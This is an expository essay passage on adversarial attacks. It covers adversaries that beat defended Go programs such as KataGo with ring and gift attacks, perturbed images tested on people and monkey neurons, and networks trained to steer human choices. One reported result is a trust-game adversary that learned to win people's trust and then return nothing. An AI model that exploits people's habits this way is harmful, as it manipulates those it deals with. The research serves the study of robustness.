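Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They first had to define robustness for Go, because a strategy has no perturbation budget (a limit on how much an attacker can change an input), and they settled on three definitions.

A program is human-robust if it never loses through blunders that a person would avoid. More exactly, it is not human-robust if an observer who knows everything about the game could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill, who would then consistently and intentionally get a much better result without hindsight. The word "intentionally" excludes a beginner who does better by luck, through unnecessary captures that she would stop making once she understood the game better.

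Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games against a defender and uses no more computing power per move than the defender does. Researchers can express it as a fraction of the computing power used to train the defender. For an adversary that wins half its games, the fraction can't exceed 1, because an attacker could repeat the defender's training and produce an equal player. An experiment can only set an upper limit on robustness, since another adversary may take less computing power to train.

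Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the defender's results improve as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues gave a program more and more search and measured how quickly it pulled ahead of a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. If a program needs a larger increase in search to overcome an adversary than to overcome its copy, search is a poor way to correct the mistake the adversary exploits.

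KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence. In December 2022, Wu spent several hours choosing and editing positions with rings, and KataGo began playing about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from them. Even this small share had an effect. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits, though it still won about 6 per cent at a single visit. The developers kept adding positions as players found new kinds of ring. But when Tseng and colleagues trained an older adversary further against these networks, it beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, again with a ring.

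Another adversary used a different method, the "gift attack", and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, so an enemy group that had been dead survives.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training data. The ring attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's fell from 91 per cent to zero at 512 visits. The researchers then trained another adversary, which builds a larger ring. It won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

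The second defence automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, a KataGo network trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved network. Each defender soon won more than 95 per cent of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. But no defender trained against the ninth and last adversary, which won 42 per cent of games against the final network at 65,536 visits. That adversary had used 26 per cent as much computing power as the network. The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate networks. With less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

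For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, whose layers mainly combine information from neighbouring points, so it might have trouble detecting that a long chain closes on itself. The researchers instead trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. It divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from all of them. At 65,536 visits the transformer won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary that builds rings. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, whereas a novice would normally win none.

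Tseng and colleagues report these results, with every adversary using 600 visits per move:

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
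| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

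Nearly all of the adversary training behind the 467 per cent figure had gone into beating KataGo. The extra training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer itself. The experiment shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but not that an adversary trained from scratch could find it with little compute.

None of the defended programs is human-robust, since an amateur who took over at the right moment could defend against these attacks practically every time. Search doesn't protect them from the strongest adversaries either. Pelrine's easiest win over a defended program was against the transformer at 65,536 visits. He copied the larger ring on his third attempt, against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. He needed over 20 attempts at 512 visits to copy the ring attack that the researchers had trained against that same network,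 and he could make the gift attack work only at a single visit. So some of the attacks that still work against the defended programs are now hard for a person to carry out.

It is harder to say whether attacks are getting more compute-intensive. In 2023, Wang and colleagues roughly projected from their training curves that getting a win rate above 90 per cent against that May's KataGo network at 4,096 visits might take about 10,000 GPU-days. Yet the adversary with the larger ring needed only 293 more GPU-days of training to win 75 per cent of games against a stronger network a year later. It built on the earlier adversary's training, as real attackers often would.

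On the other hand, defending against a known attack takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, the defenders' training took 282 GPU-days and the adversaries' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. But an attacker needs only one unknown weakness to win. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks, and that the main obstacle is the resources needed to find them.

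These figures describe KataGo in mid-2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger, stronger networks that its developers began releasing that May, so we cannot infer from the results how well the KataGo of 2025 or 2026 would resist attack. The results do show that a year and a half of training on rings had not been enough to protect the networks tested.

### Why does the network misjudge rings?

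In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wu said he suspects that the network has learned a rule for judging groups that works on chains but fails on rings. For example, such a rule could count a chain's liberties by starting at one end and, at each stone, adding the empty points beside it to the total from the next stone along, without ever turning back. The count stops at the far end of an open chain, but on a ring it returns to the start and continues. If the ring has 6 liberties and the count goes round three times, the total is 18, and a group in serious danger looks safe.

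A correct rule would have to keep track of which points it had already counted. *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* notes that this rule is mathematically more elegant than the incorrect one but harder to compute, because it needs extra memory. Programmers often make the same mistake of not tracking visited points when they write code to explore a network. Wu argues that large rings are so rare in self-play that they don't justify using the network's limited capacity to learn the harder rule. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common and easy to recognize, and they cause no trouble.

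The errors fit this pattern. When a critic doubted that it fully explained them, Wu replied that KataGo solves similar problems without a large ring and fails specifically when there is one. Tseng and colleagues found the same in their transformer. They built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White about an 80 per cent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to under 2 per cent.

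Wang and colleagues compared the activity of KataGo's network on positions with and without a ring. The largest differences appeared in a few channels (groups of values that the network computes for every point on the board) in layer 26 of about 40. Training on ring positions changed those same channels. This helps to locate the problem, but it doesn't show that the network is counting anything twice. The theory also fits awkwardly with the fact that a hand-written routine already supplies the network with liberty counts. If Wu is right, the mistake probably lies in a later judgement about whether the group is safe, not in the simple count. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* lists the counting mechanism as an open question for research on Leela Zero, and Wu wrote there that he thought his account was more likely than not to be roughly right.

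Wu first connected the faulty rule to convolution, since a network that passes information between neighbours could easily learn to count that way. The transformer's defeats show that the weakness does not require convolution, but not whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would avoid it. The rest of Wu's theory is mostly unaffected, because training that rarely includes large rings does just as little to teach a transformer the harder rule.

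This makes self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side can attack a ring, neither loses games for leaving one in danger. Tseng and colleagues found some support for this when they tested the transformer, and a convolutional network trained for comparison, at different stages of training. With more training, both networks got better at ordinary Go but lost more often to the original adversary.

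But all the programs in these experiments used deep networks and learned by self-play, so the results cannot separate the two causes. A better test would be to train a strong Go program against a varied population of opponents, including some that specialize in finding its weaknesses. If that program also misjudged rings, deep learning itself would become a more likely cause. Tseng and colleagues recommend such methods but did not test them.

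The variety of ring positions may explain why the repairs generalize so poorly. To a person, every ring attack is the same trick, but Wu points out that the positions differ in many ways that affect the fighting, such as the size of the ring, the number of liberties on each side, whether the stones inside can live, and whether the ring encloses safe space of its own. The number of possible combinations is enormous. Ordinary self-play explores the corresponding variety among normal groups, but rings come up too rarely, so an adversary can settle on a combination the network has not yet learned. On this view, the network learned nine narrow lessons where a person would have learned a single broad one.

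Wu's explanation of the gift attack is similar. The rule against repeating a position almost never changes which move is best, and the shape the adversary sets up is usually harmless. When he changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. It seems to have learned that the rule doesn't matter, which is true in nearly every game it has played.

### Would a person have such a blind spot?

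After a one-minute explanation of the ring, a novice can defend against every version of it, whereas KataGo trained for months and still lost to new versions. Part of the difference is that nobody can tell KataGo to capture the inner stones before the ring runs out of liberties. It can only learn from games, and a person who had to learn only from wins and losses would be slower too. But the lack of instruction probably does not explain the whole difference, because the nine rounds gave the network plenty of examples and it still did not form the general idea that people form easily.

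It is less clear whether human players have a similar weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before their program found it. Experts played for years without exploiting a weakness that a novice can understand, so a similar one in human players could have gone unnoticed too.

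The nearest human counterpart in Go is the trick play. This is an unsound move, usually in a corner early in the game, that gains something if the opponent gives the natural reply and loses something if she knows the right one. Players study trick plays and use them to catch stronger but unprepared opponents. Like the ring attack, they are bad moves that work only because the opponent makes a predictable mistake. They are much less powerful, though, because a trick play usually wins a corner, not the whole game, and a strong player who has seen the refutation will rarely fall for the same one again.

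Programs have such gaps in their opening knowledge too. Ryan Li, a professional, won one of his three games against the vision transformer after choosing a notoriously complicated corner opening, which the program misplayed. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers fixed by adding positions from that opening to its training. The researchers asked Li to avoid the opening in his next game, and he lost. Li had exploited the program in an ordinary way, by steering the game towards an opening he knew better than it did.

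A chess engine that gives odds starts with a handicap, such as a missing knight, and should lose to a strong player who makes no mistakes. It can still win, especially in fast games, by avoiding exchanges and keeping the position complicated until the person makes a mistake. This shows that a machine can exploit predictable human errors even from a losing position. However, the engine is also far better at chess than its opponent, so its wins do not reveal a special blind spot. A true counterpart to the ring adversary would be a program that beats professionals even though it loses to novices.

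Training an adversary against a neural network that imitates professional Go players might not produce a strategy that beats the professionals themselves. If the network had learned a faulty rule of its own for judging groups of stones, the adversary would probably find that weakness first, without revealing any weakness in the human players.

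## Do adversarial images fool human eyes?

Human vision is hard to attack because researchers have no direct access to a brain's workings, which is also why it is hard to attack a Go professional through an imitation. Most experiments on people therefore start with images built to fool networks, then test whether any of the effect carries over to people.

### Photographs seen for a fraction of a second

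In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed their experiment to make adversarial images as likely as possible to fool people. They attacked ten image networks at once, since an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also let every colour value change by 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People can notice a change of that size on a screen, but if they have time to look, it generally doesn't alter what they say the picture shows.

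The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns to interrupt further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or cabbage and broccoli, with the same pair used throughout a session. People make mistakes at that speed even with unaltered photographs, so a small additional effect could show up. The brain also has less time to use its feedback connections, which the ten networks lacked.

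Noise of any kind might cause mistakes, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its photograph. This kept the amount and texture of the noise the same but destroyed its fit with the picture. They tested both versions on two networks that they had not used to design the perturbations. The upright versions fooled these networks between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, while the inverted ones changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images.

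People also made slightly more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the inverted control. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the increase at between 4 and 9 percentage points. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 were less accurate with the upright perturbations.

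In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". With slightly larger perturbations of 40 steps, people chose the attack's target more than half the time in all three pairs. Damage to the picture alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so the perturbation must have carried some information about dogs that people could use. The preference was statistically reliable only when people answered quickly.

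When a separate group of 50 people sorted the cats and dogs without a time limit, they got 13.5 per cent of the attacked pictures wrong, compared with 8.9 per cent of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations this large may have hidden parts of the animal that people needed to see.

Elsayed and colleagues suggested two explanations for why extra time helps. People who can look for longer may really be more robust, because feedback in the brain corrects their first impression. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to different images that an attack on feedforward networks would not find. Their experiment could not show which explanation is correct.

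### A slight preference with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues ran three further experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 participants, using much smaller perturbations that changed any colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. They also removed the time limit, so the pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Each participant saw two almost identical versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat.

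In the first of the three experiments, both pictures showed the category participants were asked about. One perturbation made networks more confident of that category and the other made them less confident, but participants might simply have preferred whichever picture looked sharper. The second experiment compared a picture perturbed towards a category it did not belong to with a version that had the same perturbation flipped left to right. In the third, one version of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose which picture looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their choices changed with the question, so they were not just picking the clearer or the more distorted picture.

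In all three experiments, people favoured the picture the networks predicted. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, they chose it roughly 53 to 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In the omelette experiment, they chose it 52 per cent of the time when the change was only 2 steps. A network that had not been used to build the attack chose the predicted picture 85.3 per cent of the time.

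To compare these figures, suppose that the perturbation decides the answer on a share q of trials and that the rest are coin tosses. The predicted picture then wins with probability

q + (1 − q) ÷ 2.

On this simple model, the perturbation decided 4 in 100 answers for people (0.52 gives q = 0.04) and about 71 in 100 for the network (0.853 gives q ≈ 0.71). The human result could equally come from a slight influence on every trial. Inattentive participants would weaken the measured effect, but the gap between people and the network is too wide for inattention to explain much of it.

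None of these participants mistook an omelette for a cat. In other tests, people classified a single perturbed picture and made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps. The effect is a statistical bias in forced comparisons. It is well established, because hundreds of people made about a hundred choices each, but statistical significance does not show that an effect is large. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that even a weak effect could matter if someone used it on millions of viewers, for instance to make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy. They did not test whether such an attack would work.

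Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the model retina in front of their networks had helped the attack work on people, but Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliably strong benefit from it. Differences between the human eye and a network's input may therefore explain less of people's greater resistance to these attacks than the earlier experiment suggested.

Another 396 participants compared perturbations from two kinds of network. Convolutional networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual cortex, produced less persuasive perturbations than networks built on self-attention, the mechanism in transformers, which was not based on the visual cortex. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely. People and networks probably share a sensitivity to fine statistical patterns in natural images, which any system that learns from such images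 might pick up.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Other experiments used "fooling images", patterns that look like abstract art or television static but that a network confidently labels as an object. Their creators had called some of them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested that claim in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 200 people 48 such patterns and asked them to guess which of two labels a machine had given each one. People picked the machine's label 74 per cent of the time.

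Guessing what a machine answered is different from being fooled. Someone can see that an orange-yellow blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel without believing it is a bagel. In one version, however, Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" and offered all 48 labels, and people's answers matched the machine's about as often as when they were told to guess the machine's label.

For most of their experiments they reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the data and calculated how often the average participant agreed. The two measures give very different impressions:

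| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, name the machine's answer | 89% | 16% | 11% |

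With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person who guesses at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Random guessing would produce two or more matches 26 per cent of the time and exactly one 37 per cent of the time, so about 45 per cent of guessers (26 + 37 ÷ 2) would count as agreeing. The actual figures in the two experiments were 88 and 90 per cent, but none of the 335 participants matched the machine on as many as half the pictures.

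Dujmović and colleagues also found that a few pictures accounted for much of the agreement. One picture labelled "chainlink fence" plainly looks like a chainlink fence. Agreement was at chance or below on 21 of the 48 pictures. They suspected that people were using a colour or a curve to rule out implausible labels, and ran five experiments to test this.

The first experiment used ten of the pictures, with four labels for each. When the other three labels were drawn at random from the original list, people chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Other participants saw alternatives chosen to suit the picture, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano. They chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, although the network was more than 99 per cent confident in its labels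 with all thousand options available.

The choice of picture mattered as much as the choice of labels. For each of the ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues used the two pictures that an earlier group had judged most and least like it. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar pictures and below chance on the least similar, though the network's confidence was the same for both. Agreement was no better than chance for one type of pattern made to fool a network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers then generated static images to fool two photograph-recognition networks, and people did not agree with the networks above chance on any of them.

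Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues before publication, and the journal published the reviews alongside it. He argued that his and Zhou's conclusion had been modest and still stood. If 95 per cent of people on a diet lose some weight, he wrote, nobody can call the diet totally ineffective, even if most of them lose very little. This is a fair argument against the phrase "totally unrecognizable", but it does not support the stronger idea that people and networks recognize objects in the same way. The low average agreement counts against that idea.

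The reviewers asked Dujmović and colleagues whether two networks would agree with each other. If networks trained on different photographs also agreed only at chance, the same result in people would not show that human vision works differently. The final experiment in the published paper partly answers this question. It used 20 pictures to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. Two networks chosen at random agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10 per cent of the time. However, the researchers had picked those pictures because the networks agreed on them, and the networks, unlike the people, had all learned from the same collection of photographs.

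### The crocodile conjecture

The vision scientists Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, think this debate has become confused because researchers use the word "adversarial" too loosely. They apply to human vision the standard already used for machines. A targeted attack must be able to take any photograph the viewer recognizes and, by changing it only within a tiny limit, make the viewer see any other category chosen in advance.

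Wichmann and Geirhos give the example of a photograph of bananas. Perturbations that change no colour value by more than 1 per cent of its range can make ResNet-50, a standard image network, label the photograph a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of that size could make a person see the bananas as a crocodile. They say a refutation would have to come from a test in which people look directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and then choose between "banana" and "crocodile", with the same 1 per cent limit.

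Their main reason is that people recognize objects mostly by shape. People almost always call the cat in elephant skin a "cat", unlike most networks. A 1 per cent change can add up across thousands of pixels of texture, but it cannot move the outline of a banana very far. Wichmann and Geirhos admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether human adversarial examples exist, because the usual methods for finding them do not work on people.

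The definition rules out some images that seem to fool people the way adversarial images fool networks. Most viewers may fail to recognize an animal half hidden in poor light, but that photograph was hard to begin with, not made hard by a tiny change. Ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit support two readings from the start. An attack on a network is alarming because it works on ordinary, unambiguous photographs.

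Known visual illusions don't qualify as adversarial examples for people because they depend on special arrangements. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out of them make people see a triangle whose edges are not there. Moving the discs out of line makes the triangle vanish. No one knows how to alter an arbitrary photograph so that people make a comparable error. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that a true adversarial example for people would count as a new sort of illusion, but no known illusion meets their definition.

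Illusions still matter to the wider argument, because they show that human vision makes systematic errors that someone can exploit on purpose, as the ordinary-fallibility reading says. In one respect they are stronger than anything in the experiments with perturbed photographs, since they clearly mislead even people who know the truth and can look for as long as they like. But researchers have found that such errors lie close to every picture given to a standard network, and illusions do not show that this is true of human vision. Illusions also tend to distort a length, a brightness or an edge, and seldom make a banana look like an animal.

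Wichmann and Geirhos think that Elsayed and colleagues studied a real but different effect. Viewers in that experiment had little time to look, and were right only about 75 per cent of the time on unaltered photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They had to choose between similar things, such as cats and dogs, and the pictures were so large that much of each one fell outside the sharp centre of vision. These conditions are sensible for detecting a weak effect, but they do not show what happens when someone looks directly at an object such as a banana.

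Even so, the definition seems demanding. A network that confused only cats with dogs, and only in half of all photographs, would not meet it, yet an engineer would call that network vulnerable. The crocodile conjecture could therefore be true even if people had many narrower weaknesses. The smallest perturbations in the omelette experiment were 2 steps out of 255, or about 0.8 per cent, which is within the conjecture's 1 per cent limit, and they still shifted people's choices slightly.

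### Attacks fitted to a monkey's brain

All the attacks described so far came from networks that had never been fitted to a brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a network that was fitted to one. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway by which primates recognize objects, and searched for small changes to photographs that would alter the firing at each site as much as possible.

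The researchers started with a network with its outputs connected to the 21 sites. For each site, the network predicted which change to a photograph would raise or lower the firing most. The monkey saw the original and altered photographs for 100 milliseconds each. At the end of each day, the researchers retrained the network on the recorded responses, and the next day they used it to design better attacks. Over six days, the network learned from about 100,000 samples. With the smallest perturbations, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

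To compare neurons with the units of an artificial network, Guo and colleagues used the same measure for both:

sensitivity = average over photographs of [max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|] ÷ σ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here r(x) is the response to photograph x, and σ is how much that response normally varies from one photograph to another. The researchers measured the size of a perturbation by squaring the change to every colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. With colour values running from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white has size √3, or about 1.73, because all three of its colour values change by 1. The smallest perturbation they used had size 1, which people can barely notice.

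The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of adversarially trained networks. The comparison was also biased in the monkey's favour. The researchers knew every weight of the artificial networks and took the best of 100 searches of 250 steps each, but their model of the monkey was imperfect, so a better attack might have moved its neurons further.

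Neurons in this area often respond strongly to some kinds of object and weakly to others. With a budget of 10, the researchers altered pictures from the category each site responded to least and drove 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes a second. Pictures from the category each site responded to most produced only 216. The altered pictures usually did not look like that category.

The experiment measured firing, not recognition, so it does not show that the monkey saw something strange. Each attack targeted a single site, but recognition draws on many neurons, and a change that drastically alters the firing of one may have little effect on most of the others. A visual system can be stable as a whole even if its individual parts are fragile, and the experiment did not measure the stability of the whole.

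*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* describes image networks that learned to match recorded activity from human visual areas while they learned to classify. These networks became harder to fool, and the benefit was larger when the recordings came from later stages of visual processing. This suggests that human vision is less fragile than a standard network, since copying it should not have helped otherwise.

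### Changing what people report seeing

The monkey results suggested a better way to fool people. If adversarially trained networks are about as sensitive as the primate brain, they might also be sensitive to the same changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to design perturbations and showed the altered pictures to people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no pattern after it. Participants then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

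Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 barely affected people, but those from an adversarially trained network with the same architecture had a large effect. At the largest budget in the main tests, 30 on the same measure that Guo and colleagues used, people chose a category other than the original about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers chose the new category in advance, people reported it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. As a control, the researchers blended in part of a real photograph of the target category within the same budget, but this had no effect.

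The method worked nearly as well on ordinary pictures from the internet and social media as on carefully selected photographs, with people reporting the chosen category 55 per cent of the time. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste alone does not explain the errors. People still needed a perturbation about twice as large as a similar adversarially trained network did to be disrupted to the same degree.

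This is much closer to a real change in perception than a 52 per cent preference between two omelettes. It does not refute the crocodile conjecture, though, because Gaziv and colleagues changed the pictures by almost eight times as much as Wichmann and Geirhos allow. The pictures had 150,528 colour values, so a total of 30 works out at a typical change of 30 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.077 per value. That is nearly 8 per cent of the range, or about 20 steps out of 255. If every value changed by the full 1 per cent allowed, the total would be only 3.9.

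Changes that large also make it unclear whether people who give a new label are wrong. An altered image counts as an attack only if the right answer stays the same. Elsayed and colleagues could say that hurried viewers had made a mistake, because people with more time still gave the original label. Gaziv and colleagues also scored answers against the original label, but the effect they found did not fade with longer viewing, at least up to 800 milliseconds. If most people call an altered picture of a dog a crab, the changes may be an efficient way of turning it into a picture of a crab. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raises the same problem with common attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, because those attacks often changed the label that people gave too.

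Even on that less exciting interpretation, the experiment is evidence against a limit built into the architecture. The standard and adversarially trained networks had the same architecture, but only the adversarially trained version yielded changes that mattered to people. Much of the difference between networks and human vision under attack therefore comes from how engineers usually train networks. The experiment doesn't show whether more training would remove the rest.

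Adversarially trained networks may share some of our sensitivities to small changes and still sort objects by quite different evidence than primates use. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* measures how closely two systems' evidence for one category over another rises and falls together from picture to picture. Nine adversarially trained networks scored 0.27 when compared with recordings from monkeys' visual areas, slightly worse than ordinary networks. Networks with similar adversarial training scored 0.69 when compared with each other.

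### What a matched test would need

Existing comparisons are uneven because an attack designed on one network starts out much better fitted to another network than to a brain. Veerabadran and colleagues used neither the people nor the network they tested to build the attack, so in that sense access was equal. But the tested network, unlike the people, was closely related to the networks that had been used. That must explain some of the difference between the two scores, 52 per cent for people and 85.3 per cent for the network, though nobody knows how much.

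The remedy is to fit the search to people. Guo and colleagues did this for single sites in a monkey's brain, and *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* reports a search guided by monkeys' behaviour. The animals had to report when a light-driven implant was stimulating their visual cortex. The researchers altered pictures a little at a time and kept those that made the animals report stimulation when there was none. After about five rounds and 1,000 to 5,000 showings, they had pictures that produced false reports at least 60 per cent of the time. This kind of search can evidently find weaknesses in a living visual system with a practical number of trials, though falsely reporting stimulation is very different from mistaking a banana for a crocodile.

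Researchers could build a human version by training a model on many people's answers to perturbed photographs. They would design new perturbations against the model, test them on people, retrain the model and repeat, then try the final images on new participants. They would have to start from ordinary photographs, aim at unrelated categories, keep each perturbation within a limit such as 1 per cent, and let participants look directly at the picture for as long as they wanted. To check that the right answer had not changed, they could show the original and altered pictures side by side. If people saw a crocodile in one and bananas in the other while agreeing that the two pictures were nearly identical, the mistake would be hard to explain away.

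Finding out whether such a perturbation exists would be hard. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) describes the effect of targeted noise on activity in human visual areas as unknown, and tests very faint perturbations only on network models of brain scans. A failed search would at first be weak evidence that none exists, since early attacks on neural networks sometimes failed only because the search got stuck.

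Researchers could make the comparison fairer much sooner by giving attackers of networks no more access than attackers of people have. They would get a few thousand noisy answers and a stand-in model of a different design. Papernot and colleagues came close to this in their attack on Amazon's classifier, which nearly always succeeded, but that classifier had no special defences and only had to read digits. If an adversarially trained photograph network held up much better under these limits, part of the apparent robustness of human vision would come from its attackers' limited access.

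## How easily can people's beliefs and decisions be steered?

The Go adversary practised on a frozen copy of KataGo. People can't be copied this way, but researchers have found a partial substitute for simple decisions. They train a neural network to imitate the choices that many people make, let an attacker practise on the network, and then try the attack on new people.

### An adversary that practises on an imitation

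Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their attackers in three steps:

1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They then trained a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict each person's next choice.
2. They froze this imitation and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled the rewards or pictures that the imitation received, and training favoured whatever led the imitation to behave as the researchers wanted.
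3. They set the adversary on new people. The imitation no longer made choices. In two of the three tasks, it followed what each person did and updated its summary, which the adversary used to decide what that person would get next.

Training the adversary directly on people would have been impractical because people respond slowly and training needs a huge number of examples. For the first task, the researchers tried training runs of up to 900,000 steps.

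In that task, 157 people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. After each choice, they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side over the task, so someone who always chose left would have earned the same as someone who always chose right. Yet people chose the side the adversary favoured 70 per cent of the time.

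Simulations suggest that the adversary did this through timing. It placed rewards on the favoured side when a person was likely to choose that side, and on the other side when she was unlikely to choose it and so unlikely to see them. If she tended to switch back after an unrewarded try on the other side, it placed that side's rewards right after such a try.

The simple model applied earlier to the perturbed photographs assumes that the attack decides some answers and coin tosses decide the rest. Under that model, a score of 70 per cent means that the adversary decided 40 choices in 100, compared with 4 in 100 for the faintest perturbation of the omelette pictures. The adversary scored 76.4 per cent against its own imitation of people. The expected score without any steering is 50 per cent, so the attack kept about three-quarters of its effect (20 points out of 26.4) when it moved from the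 imitation to real people. However, a choice between two squares is much easier to imitate than the play of a Go professional.

The attack was also tailored to human habits. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the same adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each option gives, it scored only 55.2 per cent. An adversary trained on Q-learning scored 73.4 per cent against that algorithm but 58.1 per cent against the model that imitated people.

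The second task tested self-control. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. Rare shapes appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no data on how any individual was doing. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

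The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner could return any part of the tripled sum. When the researchers trained the adversary to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Nobody had programmed this strategy. A version trained to equalize both sides' earnings steered people towards sending more, which let it share the proceeds more evenly.

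It is debatable whether the people who chose between squares made a mistake. They judged each side by the rewards they had seen, which is sensible when nobody is controlling what they see. But the same could be said of KataGo's way of judging groups. In both cases, the adversary exploited a rule that usually works well by creating conditions in which it fails. The Go adversary succeeded more often, though. It won 97 per cent of its games, while people still chose the square they were being steered away from 30 per cent of the time.

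### Persuasion by machines

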